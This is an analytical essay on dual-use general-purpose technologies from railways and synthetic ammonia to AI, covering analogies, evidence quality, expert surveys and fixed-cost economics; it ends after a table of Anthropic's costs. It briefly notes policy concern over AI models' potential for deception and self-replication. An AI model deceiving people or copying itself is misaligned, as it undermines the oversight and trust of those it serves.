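# Recurring harms and concentration of power in dual-use general-purpose technologies, from railways to AI

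## What makes a technology general-purpose, dual-use and controlled by a few?

Railways, the telegraph, electricity, radio and computer networks spread through almost every part of the economy and changed how states fight and govern. Nuclear fission and genetic engineering have spread less widely, but they raised similar worries about misuse and about who decides on their use. Artificial intelligence (AI) now belongs with these technologies because it is used in offices, laboratories and armies, and because the most capable systems need computing equipment that few organisations can afford.

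Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones. Control is concentrated when a few firms or states decide who may use a technology, for what and at what price. A technology with one of these properties need not have the others, and the historical cases combine them in different ways.

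### General-purpose technology

The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set three criteria for a general-purpose technology in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), a working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. First, the technology is pervasive, meaning that many sectors use it as an input. Second, it has inherent potential for improvement. The price of a kilobit of computer memory, for instance, fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent by the time they wrote. Third, it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that improvements in the technology make research more productive in the sectors that use it, and inventions in those sectors make it more worthwhile to improve the technology further.

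The electric motor is an example of a general-purpose technology. Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900, and over 80 per cent by 1930. A steam-driven factory carried power to its machines through shafts and belts, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to the engine. Once each machine could have its own small motor, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This raised productivity by much more than the energy savings alone.

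The makers of the motor captured only part of that gain, and a factory owner who found a new use for motors also benefited everyone else by enlarging the market. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if suppliers and users deal only through ordinary market purchases, both will innovate too little and too late. Growth then depends on how a few markets are organised, so who controls a general-purpose technology matters even to people who never buy it directly.

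The criteria leave room for disagreement about which technologies qualify. For the period since the Industrial Revolution, the strictest lists contain the steam engine, electricity and, with some doubt, information technology. Longer lists run to two dozen entries and begin with the domestication of plants. The economic historian Alexander Field objected in 2011 that the category does not identify the technologies that matter, because the cotton gin had large effects with a single purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but trivial effects. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that a pen has many close substitutes and a general-purpose technology has none. They accept that inventions outside the category can have some of the same effects, and that the boundary is a matter of degree.

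They also separate two definitions that other writers blur. The narrow one requires a general-purpose technology to have many uses. The wide one, which they prefer, requires only that it be widely used, even if it does a single thing. Railways meet only the wide definition, since they do little except move goods and people, which almost every industry needs.

Attempts to test with data whether a technology is general-purpose have not settled much. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined how widely later patents in different industries cited electrical patents, reasoning that a general-purpose invention should be cited across industries. They found electrical patents less general than chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues answer that a washing machine patent has no need to cite the inventions that supply its electricity, and that factory owners never patented much of the reorganisation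 that electric motors made possible. This is a convincing criticism of patent counts. But they also argue that evidence can prove that a technology is general-purpose but almost never that it isn't, because a later study might find what earlier ones missed. Under that rule, the list of general-purpose technologies will tend to grow, which was part of Field's complaint.

A general-purpose technology does not necessarily speed up economic growth. The preprint *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and reports that the spread of electricity in the early twentieth century brought no general boost to productivity. Bekar and colleagues exclude such economy-wide effects from their definition of a general-purpose technology. They give the example of lasers, which shops,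 hospitals and observatories all use, but which fitted into the existing economy without upheaval.

### Two senses of dual use

Export-control law uses "dual-use" in the civilian and military sense. American regulations count an item as dual-use if it has civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-related ones. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the European think tank CFG, takes a similar definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls.

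Biologists and ethicists more often use "dual-use" to mean that the same work can do great good or great harm. Taken literally, that covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes, though nobody would hold their manufacturers responsible. One remedy they consider is to require a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malice or negligence, which would make the definition usable.

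A technology can be dual-use in one sense and not the other. Around 2012 scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air among mammals, and justified the work as protection for public health. Critics feared a pandemic, and the United States froze federal funding for such research until 2017. The dispute did not involve any transfer from civilian to military hands. Conversely, an army that uses a commercial computer to plan its food supplies puts a civilian technology to military use without any special danger to the public. Governments have not settled on one sense for AI. CFG points out that the 2023 US executive order on AI applied the term "dual-use" to general-purpose models partly because of their potential for deception and self-replication, while the European Union's AI Act covers some of the same dangers without using the term.

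A dual-use technology is not necessarily general-purpose. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, a study of electricity and military strength, give the example of aircraft engines, which improved steadily and served both airlines and air forces but had a limited range of applications. Bekar and colleagues, who use a wide definition, do count the aeroplane as general-purpose. General-purpose technologies, however, are almost always dual-use, because armed forces buy power, transport, communications and machinery like any other large organisation.

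### Synthetic ammonia

Crops need nitrogen in a chemically reactive form, and so do the makers of explosives. At the start of the twentieth century both depended on limited natural sources, notably saltpetre from Chile. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent on a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, by reacting it with hydrogen over iron at high temperature and pressure:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

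Carl Bosch, of the chemical firm BASF, developed the reaction on an industrial scale. A manufacturer can turn the ammonia into fertiliser, or oxidise it to nitric acid and use that to make explosives such as ammonium nitrate, nitroglycerine or TNT. Making the ammonia is the difficult step for both uses, so a country that can produce fertiliser this way has already done most of the work needed to produce explosives.

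Germany used the Haber-Bosch process for both fertiliser and explosives within a few years. According to an American Scientist review of Vaclav Smil's history of the process, *Enriching the Earth*, BASF's plant switched from fertiliser to artillery explosives in 1914, when the Royal Navy was blockading Chilean nitrate. Bosch, worried about air raids, then proposed a second plant in Saxony with a sixfold increase in capacity. By the spring of 1917 the two plants were producing nitrate in bulk, and Germany could keep fighting despite the blockade.

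Erisman, Sutton, Galloway and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimated that nitrogen from the process fed 48 per cent of humanity in 2008. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed* also gives a figure of about half. Erisman and colleagues also link the process to between 100 and 150 million deaths in the armed conflicts of the twentieth century. Their food estimate takes into account how many people farms could have supported without the process, allowing for a 20 per cent rise in yields from other improvements between 1950 and 2000. But their figure for deaths appears to be the toll of wars in which armies used ammunition made with synthetic ammonia, with no estimate of how many people would have died anyway.

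Ammonia synthesis is thus dual-use in both senses, but it is not general-purpose. Like the cotton gin in Field's example, it had enormous effects through a small number of uses. About four fifths of the output goes into fertiliser.

### Control, harm and power

The history of ammonia also shows three forms of control. The first is ownership, which BASF had over the patents and the plants. The second is control of a chokepoint, an input or route that users cannot do without and few suppliers control. Before the process existed, Chile had the necessary saltpetre and the British navy could close the sea route to it. Haber's discovery removed this chokepoint for Germany, and the *Award ceremony speech* for his Nobel Prize says the war had shown every country the need to produce essential goods at home. The third form is legal authority over use, which can override ownership. At the peace negotiations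 in Versailles, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*, Bosch kept the plants open but in return had to let the French use the patent.

The same distinctions apply to AI. A company may own a model but rent the computers that run it. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, as CFG note, but the specialised chips are physical goods that governments can trace, so they are the most likely chokepoint. The United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it owns neither the chips nor the firms that design them.

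Harm means death, injury, loss of livelihood or liberty, or damage to the environment that people depend on. It need not involve an enemy or a criminal. In 1921 a silo holding about 4,500 tonnes of fertiliser exploded at BASF's Oppau works and killed at least 560 people. Ordinary use can also cause harm. Erisman and colleagues calculate that farming used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen from the Haber-Bosch process in 2005, of which people consumed 17 million in their food. Much of the rest escaped into air and water, where it feeds algal blooms and reduces plant diversity.

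Power is the ability to decide what other people can do, or to make them worse off if they refuse. It may be economic, political, military or informational, and it becomes concentrated when fewer people hold a growing share of it and others find it harder to check them. Control of a technology can be concentrated without giving its holders much power over people. An electricity company may be the only supplier in its region and still have little power over its customers if a regulator sets its prices and the law requires it to connect everyone. Whether control leads to power depends on such checks and on whether people have alternatives.

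### The comparison cases

The ratings below are judgements about each technology when it was widely used. The ratings for control are the roughest, because control varied between countries and over time.

| Technology | General-purpose? | Dual-use? | Concentrated control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Yes, on the wide definition | Yes: freight and troops | High on each route, through ownership of the track |
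| Telegraph | Doubtful | Yes: commercial and military messages | High, through ownership of lines and cables |
| Electricity | Yes, the standard example | Yes: factories and weapon systems | Mixed: high over supply, low over use |
| Radio | Doubtful | Yes: broadcasting and military signals | High over transmission, through licences; low over reception |
| Nuclear fission | No | Yes: power stations and bombs | High, through materials and law |
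| Computer networks and encryption | Yes for networks; encryption is narrower | Yes: commerce, espionage and crime | Mixed: open methods, fewer owners of infrastructure |
| Genetic engineering | Emerging | Yes, mainly in the beneficial and harmful sense | Low to moderate |
| AI | Plausible | Yes, in both senses | High for the most capable models, lower for open-weight ones |

The telegraph and radio are doubtful examples of general-purpose technologies because they only carried messages or signals. Many industries used them, as they used railways, but it is less clear that either led to comparable further inventions in most of the fields that adopted it. Under a strict classification, both could also count as applications of electricity.

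Some lists of general-purpose technologies include nuclear energy. Ding and Dafoe describe the military applications of fission (nuclear weapons) as relatively bounded, even though those weapons had wide and hard-to-predict effects on strategy. A civilian reactor mainly makes electricity, which a grid can also get from coal, water or wind. Fission therefore fails the test of having no close substitutes, but states guard it more tightly than anything else in the table.

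Genetic engineering is nearly the opposite case. Bekar and colleagues class biotechnology as an emerging general-purpose technology because researchers can use the same methods for cutting and joining DNA to make many different products. These methods don't require a rare material like enriched uranium. Grinbaum and Adomaitis write that a public registry of standard biological parts made do-it-yourself construction easier. Patents and safety rules still restrict particular uses, so the rating is low to moderate.

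Whether a few companies control electricity depends on whether control means deciding who has access to it or how it is used. A supplier can influence who gets current and at what price, but has little control over what customers do with it. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can also refuse particular requests. It loses that ability if it releases the model as open-weight, which means anyone with enough hardware can download and run its trained parameters.

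The comparison includes only dual-use technologies, so the table of eight cannot show that dual use is independent of the other properties. The submarine, which Ding and Dafoe contrast with electricity, is a helpful example from outside the table because it transformed naval war but had few other uses. The table is more informative about whether being general-purpose is independent of being controlled by a few. Fission is tightly controlled but has narrow uses, while electricity has the widest use of the eight and is only partly controlled.

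### Does AI meet the criteria?

Recent assessments lean towards counting AI as a general-purpose technology, with reservations about timing. Kishtainy (2025) argues in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that AI may prove as transformative as steam or electricity, but that the full economic effect will take time and depend on how organisations and governments respond. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) apply the criteria to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. They contrast general-purpose technologies with the light bulb, which raised output per hour permanently but stopped adding to growth once everyone had one. They regard generative AI's future effect on productivity as uncertain.

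Generative models most clearly meet the criterion of potential for improvement. They have matched human performance on one test after another, and researchers have had to keep writing harder ones. They also have a wide range of possible uses, since one model can draft a contract, write a program and answer a customer.

Pervasiveness, however, means actual use, and firms can adopt a technology without using it much. Ding and Dafoe argue that an army's purchase of a single electric dynamo should not count as electrification. Use can differ widely even between rich countries long after a technology arrives. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the rate of computerisation in the United States was nearly double Japan's between 2000 and 2005, decades after the first personal computers. Counting every firm with some use of AI is similar to counting the purchase of a dynamo. The horsepower figures for American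 factories are a better model because they measured how much of the work ran on the new technology. That share took about thirty years to go from marginal to dominant.

Innovational complementarity is the hardest criterion to judge. It requires that the users of AI invent things themselves, such as new products or new ways of organising a business. Field tests have found that generative AI makes people more productive at writing, programming and answering calls, but speeding up a call centre is closer to installing electric light bulbs than to redesigning a factory around electricity. Baily and colleagues call generative AI's effect on the process of innovation a crucial open question.

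## What evidence supports comparing AI with earlier technologies?

Nobody can yet observe AI's effects on an economy or a political system over several decades, so people often try to anticipate them by comparing AI with older technologies such as electricity, the atomic bomb or the internet. A historical case can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. For example, a single explosion proves that a kind of accident can happen, but not that it happens often.

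### Four uses of a historical case

A historical case can show that something is possible, even if the case has very little in common with AI. The explosion of the Oppau fertiliser silo in 1921 showed that a product for farmers could kill hundreds of people at once. Soviet spies took secrets from the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the first atomic bombs, which shows that even wartime security can fail. An AI company that plans to keep its methods secret therefore has reason to worry about theft, but it can't infer from this case how likely a theft is.

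A case can also show a mechanism, meaning the steps by which a feature of a technology causes a harm or shifts power. For the comparison to hold, AI must share every step, but it may differ in everything else. For example, Britain's blockade of Chilean nitrate threatened Germany's supply of explosives only while making them required that nitrate. Someone who argues that a government could hold back AI developers by denying them chips must show that developers need the chips, that few firms can supply them and that the government can stop the sales. The argument would fail if developers could train powerful models on ordinary computers, just as the blockade stopped threatening Germany's explosives once Haber's process provided a substitute for the nitrate.

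Estimating how often something happens requires many cases, including some in which it didn't happen. Individual cases can differ a lot from AI, as long as AI doesn't differ from the group as a whole in a way that would change the rate. For instance, if private firms had accidents more often than state laboratories, a rate calculated from state laboratories would be too low for private firms.

Copying a policy from an earlier technology requires the most similarity, because AI has to share both the mechanism that made the policy work and the political conditions in which governments accepted it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. An equivalent for AI would need something that inspectors could measure and governments willing to let them in.

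### How writers on AI use analogies

People can find a comparison to suit almost any view of AI. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies under five headings: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, a very good autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser) and what side effects it has (pollution, for example). The analogies include nuclear weapons, "the new electricity", a tool for concentrating power and a tool for resisting it.

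Maas argues that an analogy cannot be simply wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and that the choice of analogy affects policy from research funding to court rulings. In lawsuits over image generators, artists' lawyers have described the models as collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Their opponents compare the models to an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps none. These descriptions favour different verdicts, but whether a model stores copies depends on how it works and cannot be settled by analogy. Maas also cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured policing, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to public-health measures. Since a metaphor can change opinions whether or not it is accurate, an analogy's popularity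 is not evidence that it is suitable.

The nuclear comparison is especially common in work on AI policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined AI with nuclear terms, and then followed up their references. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations or that mentioned the analogy without examining a nuclear case. That left 43 works, which fall into four problem areas:

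- **Early development:** how scientists and governments tried to control fission in the 1930s and 1940s, for example through secrecy or international ownership.
- **International security:** arms races and deterrence, including a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rival states would hold back from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI projects.
- **International institutions:** mainly whether AI needs a body like the IAEA.
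- **Domestic safety:** what AI regulators could learn from the licensing, inspection and liability rules for nuclear power stations.

Hatz argues that several uses of the analogy between AI and nuclear technology do not require close similarity, though critics often object that the two are too different to compare usefully. Nuclear strategists developed concepts, such as deterrence, that help analysts describe rivalry over AI and state exactly where it differs from nuclear rivalry. Past failures can serve as warnings. Proposals that once seemed extreme widen the range of options people are prepared to discuss. In 1946 the United States formally proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities (the Baruch Plan), so a similar proposal for AI is not unthinkable.

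Hatz is right that an analogy can widen the range of options without much similarity, because it only has to show what is possible. But the nuclear case is slight evidence of what is possible, since the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Warnings need more similarity than Hatz suggests. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This is a warning for AI only if the same mechanism applies and today's rivals would see a proposal in the same way. Other warnings rest on a difference between the two technologies. Many of the writers Hatz reviewed conclude that a copy of the IAEA would fail for AI because software is harder to monitor than uranium. The 43 reviewed works also cannot show how useful the analogy is overall, since Hatz excluded writers who dismissed it without studying a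 nuclear case.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the American research organisation RAND, compared four technologies with generative AI. Vermeer chose them because influential people had already proposed copying parts of their governance, and because they differ from one another. His ratings of the characteristics that matter most for governance are as follows.

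| Technology | Risks to safety or security? | Dual-use? | Hard for newcomers to develop? | Controllable physical assets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The "No" for dual use in genetic engineering refers to policy around 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms.

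Vermeer's lessons depend on how AI develops, so he does not choose one of the four technologies as the best match. If AI poses grave risks, takes great resources to build and relies on hardware that governments can track, elements of nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to private standard-setting bodies, as they did with the internet. If dangerous systems become cheap to build, he recommends an approach closer to that used for genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on limits. He warns against repeating the American export controls on encryption, which failed to keep strong encryption from determined users and weakened security at home. Governments therefore cannot use these precedents to choose a policy until someone establishes which of these conditions hold for AI.

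The four cases in Vermeer's table can settle little. Scientists obeyed the first moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, while the encryption controls collapsed. The table classifies encryption as dual-use with no controllable physical assets, and genetic engineering as not dual-use with assets that could be controlled. Because the two cases differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered, or whether either did. The later history of genetic engineering suggests that factors other than the technology itself explain part of the outcome. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies in defiance of existing rules. Vermeer points out that the researchers of the 1970s were a small community discussing narrow technical questions, whereas gene editing in embryos involves more people, more money and harder ethical disagreements.

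### Choosing cases by their outcome

People remember technologies that had large effects, and a study that begins with notorious disasters can find a pattern that does not exist. Suppose there have been 40 technologies, 30 under concentrated control and 10 under dispersed control, and that 40 per cent of each group caused great harm:

| Control | Great harm | No great harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
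| Concentrated | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Dispersed | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Choosing cases because the result of interest occurred, which researchers call selection on the outcome, can make an unrelated factor look like a cause. Suppose a historian studies only harmful technologies and finds that 12 of 16 were under concentrated control. If three quarters of the harmless technologies were also under concentrated control, then control made no difference to whether a technology caused harm.

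The general relation is:

(concentrated ÷ dispersed, among harmful cases) = (concentrated ÷ dispersed, among all cases) × (harm rate under concentrated control ÷ harm rate under dispersed control)

In the example, 12 ÷ 4 = (30 ÷ 10) × (0.4 ÷ 0.4), or 3 = 3 × 1. The historian knows only the figure on the left. The historian can't work out the ratio of the harm rates, which is the figure that matters, without knowing how common concentrated control is among all technologies.

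Studying only the technologies that caused great harm can make the safer form of control look more dangerous. If 9 of 30 technologies under concentrated control caused great harm, compared with 6 of 10 under dispersed control, concentrated control would account for most of the harmful cases, even though great harm was twice as likely under dispersed control.

Almost every large early state depended on farming, so a study of those states alone might conclude that farming leads to states. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) instead examined 88 regions where agriculture had become common by 500 BCE. In 23 per cent of them, no state controlling at least 100,000 square kilometres appeared before 1500 CE. So farming may be necessary for a large state, but it is not sufficient.

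The technologies that people usually compare with AI, from railways to the atomic bomb, are famous for their consequences. Cases chosen for their outcomes can show that a harm is possible, and a detailed history of one disaster can show how it happened. But they cannot show that a feature they all share makes harm more likely, because that feature may be equally common among technologies that nobody remembers.

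### Single cases, shared histories and missing counterfactuals

Many arguments about AI rely on a single case, often the atomic bomb. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early plans for international control of nuclear weapons, warned about drawing conclusions from a sample of one. A single case has many features, and any of them could explain the result. The United States built the bomb in secret, in wartime and under military direction, and nobody can tell from that history alone which of these conditions shaped what followed.

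Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, observes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, because nobody can rerun events with one thing changed. Vermeer counts it as an unequivocal success of governance that only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons and that none has used them in war since 1945. Knowing how much governance contributed would require knowing what would have happened without it. The closest available comparison is President Kennedy's forecast that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the weapons by the 1970s, but that forecast may have been too pessimistic. Some governments may also have decided against the bomb because of its cost or because an ally promised to protect them.

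Adding more technologies to the comparison provides less evidence than their number suggests, because their histories are not independent. Telegraph companies ran their lines beside railways, and radio and computer networks both depend on electricity. People also copy ideas about control from one technology to the next. Proposals to pause AI research, for example, echo the moratorium on genetic engineering. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for such a pause in a 2023 open letter, had issued a set of "Asilomar AI Principles" in 2017. If one technology's rules resemble another's because officials copied them, the two cases provide little more evidence than one. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* addresses it by reconstructing how societies descended from common ancestors and allowing for what they inherited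 when testing whether intensive farming, cereal crops and writing contributed to the rise of states. Researchers cannot do the same for technologies because no such family tree exists for them.

### Stronger designs

The best historical evidence that a technology caused an outcome comes from natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the outcome determines who gets the technology or when. For example, hills can block a radio signal, so researchers can estimate a broadcast's effect by comparing villages that could hear it with similar villages that could not. The method fails if the hills affected the outcome in another way, perhaps by keeping out soldiers or traders, and its results may apply only to places like those in the study.

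In a paired comparison, a researcher picks two cases that are alike in most respects but differ in the one under study. For example, Ding and Dafoe compared electricity, which had many uses, with the submarine, which had few. This is more informative than a single case, especially if the researcher can trace how the difference led to different results. But no two technologies are alike in every other respect, and the researcher usually knows both outcomes when choosing the pair.

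A whole-population dataset includes every case in a defined group, or a sample drawn without regard to the outcome. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe built a dataset on military technologies to study arms control. This design avoids selecting cases by their outcome, and it is the only one of the three that can estimate how often something happens. It ranks lower as evidence of cause because the cases differ in ways the data may not record. A dataset that follows the same cases over time gives better evidence of cause because it can show what changed first.

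### What drove the growth of states?

The study of early states by Turchin and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*, shows what a large historical dataset can achieve. It examined why human societies grew from groups of hundreds or a few thousand people to states of many millions, using data from the Seshat historical databank on 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. These societies occupied 35 areas, which the project chose so that each of ten world regions had places where complex societies arose early, late and in between. This selection keeps the sample from including only successful states.

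The researchers measured three outcomes:

- **Scale:** the population and territory of a society and the size of its largest settlement.
- **Hierarchy:** the average number of levels in its army, administration and settlements.
- **Governance:** how many of 11 specialised features it had, such as full-time officials, judges and a legal code.

Researchers tested 17 possible causes of the growth of states, drawn from rival theories. Some theories hold that states grew because they provided useful services such as irrigation, roads and markets. Others attribute the growth to class conflict, religion, farming or war.

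To separate cause from correlation, the researchers used conditions in one century to predict a society's size and complexity in the next, allowing for how large and complex it already was. They compared more than 100,000 combinations of possible causes, using a score that rewards accurate prediction and penalises unnecessary variables.

Agriculture and military technology were consistently the best predictors. The strongest was the spread of iron and cavalry, which predicted all three outcomes: scale, hierarchy and governance. A broader measure of military technology predicted hierarchy and governance, but its effect on scale was not statistically significant. Theories based on useful services did poorly. Even the best models that combined services with farming fell short by 23 to 63 points, and by the usual rule a gap of 10 points leaves the weaker model with essentially no support.

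For scale, the best-supported model led to this equation:

Scaleₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2 Scaleₜ − 0.04 Scaleₜ² + 0.10 Agriₜ + 0.00002 AgriLagₜ + 0.16 IronCavₜ + εₜ

Here *t* is the century, *Agri* the crop yield in tonnes per hectare, *AgriLag* the number of years since the region adopted agriculture, and ε random variation. *IronCav* is 0 where a region has neither iron nor cavalry and 2 where it has both. Scale is logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold increase. When iron and cavalry arrive together, they add 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 in the first century, which roughly doubles a society's scale. An extra tonne per hectare adds 0.10, which increases scale by about a quarter. The negative squared term slows growth as societies get larger, so they settle at a new level until something else changes. The historical record shows a similar pattern. In each major part of Eurasia, empires larger than three million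 square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry, and the maximum size then stayed about the same for nearly two thousand years.

The argument depends on military technology having helped cause large states, not resulted from them. Turchin and colleagues point out that mounted warfare began only once, among stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas, and spread from there. A companion study using Seshat data, *Rise of the war machines*, found that world population, contact between regions, iron and horse riding predicted advances in military technology, while the size and sophistication of individual states played no major role. This is good evidence against the idea that large states simply produced better weapons.

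How the researchers quantified history is more open to criticism. Their main theory is about war, but they had no direct record of how intense warfare was across ten thousand years. They used the variety and sophistication of weapons and defences instead, reasoning that people pay for expensive armour when their neighbours threaten them. They report a correlation above 0.9 between this measure and a separate measure of warfare intensity. Even so, new weapons could enlarge a state in several ways. The threat of war might force people to organise, a well-armed ruler might conquer weaker neighbours, or cavalry might help a government put down revolts in distant provinces. The data do not distinguish between these mechanisms, which have different implications for who gains power. Iron also made better farm tools, as the researchers acknowledge, so part of its effect may come from better farming.

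Many other variables record only whether something was present, so a kingdom with one market gets the same score for trade as an empire with thousands. Such rough measurement makes a real cause harder to detect, which may have put some of the rival theories at a disadvantage. Turchin and colleagues say, however, that the project put similar effort into coding both kinds of theory. Where records were missing or experts disagreed, the researchers ran the analysis with many plausible values. This is reasonable for occasional gaps, but it cannot correct the bias that arises if some kinds of society were more likely to leave records than others.

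Galton's problem also affects the result for cavalry. One invention spread across a continent, so the regions it reached are not separate trials, even though it reached them at different times. The researchers could add terms for geographical spread and common ancestry to their model, but the idea that cavalry mattered came from earlier work on some of the same history. Other databases provide little independent confirmation. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative and theoretical research on history, identifies eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat. Turchin and colleagues call for much better coverage of Africa and the Americas, and accept that more data could change their results.

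Natural experiments supplement the statistics. Spanish colonists brought horses to North America in the sixteenth century, and by the eighteenth the Comanches controlled the southern Great Plains. Hawaii was divided among rival chiefdoms until Kamehameha I united the islands using Western weapons, which had arrived in the late eighteenth century. In both places the technology came from outside, which makes its effect easier to see. But larger political units formed in both cases, and a fair test would also count the places where horses or guns arrived and no larger unit formed.

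The study supports the claim that a military technology can, over centuries, change how large and hierarchical states become. It is much weaker evidence about concentrated control of AI, because stateless societies could make weapons and armour as easily as states could, whereas few organisations can build a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). The data also end in 1900, before most of the technologies that people compare with AI had any effect.

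### Expert judgement

When there is no historical data, researchers often ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who had worked or published on AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

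One of the 24 risks the experts considered was that AI would concentrate power and resources among those with access to powerful systems, leaving others with an unfair share of the benefits. On average, they put the probability of this causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 25) if governments and companies took no additional measures, and at 11 per cent with practical, cost-effective measures. When everyone chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5 per cent included concentration of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

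The 18 per cent is hard to interpret because "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, financial losses above 100 billion dollars, or damage to whole societies, such as the global collapse of democracy. One expert might have pictured a dictatorship and another an expensive monopoly. The figure is also an average, and the researchers report that the experts differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. The researchers set a formal test of agreement for who was vulnerable and who was responsible, but not for how severe a harm would be. The experts agreed more about vulnerability, for example that AI users were extremely vulnerable to this concentration of power.

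The panel may also be unusually worried about AI, as Saeri and colleagues accept. Some experts nominated themselves, and each person estimated probabilities only for risks they claimed to know about. People who expect AI to be dangerous are presumably more likely to study the subject and to answer a long survey on it. The researchers could track invitations to 826 experts, of whom 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues also cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

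Even unanimous agreement among the experts would be weaker evidence than a good natural experiment, paired comparison or dataset. Those designs compare what happened in different places or periods, so they can show that a researcher's hypothesis is wrong. The survey records expectations, which nobody can check until the outcomes are known. The experts' opinions are also not independent, because many have read the same papers and reasoned from the same few historical cases, and they see one another's answers under the Delphi method. Surveying more experts would make the average more precise but would not correct a mistake they all shared. Saeri and colleagues say that the lack of historical base rates makes estimates for concentration of power especially hard to calibrate.

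The experts' reasons may be more useful than their percentages. One expert argued that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that this advantage reinforces itself. Researchers can check this mechanism against the history of railways or electricity without waiting until 2030.

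## Why do a few firms come to control such technologies?

A firm's lead in a new technology may disappear as others copy the technology. But the lead can also grow because of high fixed costs, network effects, control of a chokepoint, exclusive deals with suppliers or customers, or the purchase of failed rivals after an investment bust. American railways, telegraphs, oil refineries and power companies provide examples of each of these causes.

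### Fixed costs

A fixed cost is one that a firm pays however much it sells, such as the cost of laying a railway track. If *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the cost of supplying one more unit and *q* the number of units sold, then:

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose the fixed cost *F* is $100 million and the cost of each additional unit *c* is $1. Two firms that sell 50 million units each have an average cost of $3, while one firm that sells 100 million has an average cost of $2. The larger firm can make a profit at a price between $2 and $3, where either of the smaller firms would lose money. A newcomer that sells 10 million units has an average cost of $11.

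High fixed costs also make competition hard to sustain. Once two railways have paid for parallel tracks, each gains from any sale above the $1 it costs to supply one more unit. If they cut the price to $1.50 to win each other's customers and still sell 50 million units each, each earns only $25 million towards its fixed cost of $100 million. Eventually one goes bankrupt or sells out to the other, or the two agree to raise prices. American railways did all three in the nineteenth century.

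The advantage of size shrinks as the market grows. If each firm sold a billion units, its average cost would be $1.10, and a merger would save only five cents a unit. A growing market therefore has room for more competitors, unless fixed costs grow too.

AI developers have a similar cost structure, since they pay once to train a model and then pay for computing each time someone uses it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The figures in the table, some of which are estimates, come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The last two rows divide each cost by revenue.

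| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | $0.36 |
| Serving customers, per dollar of revenue | $0.88 | $0.15 |

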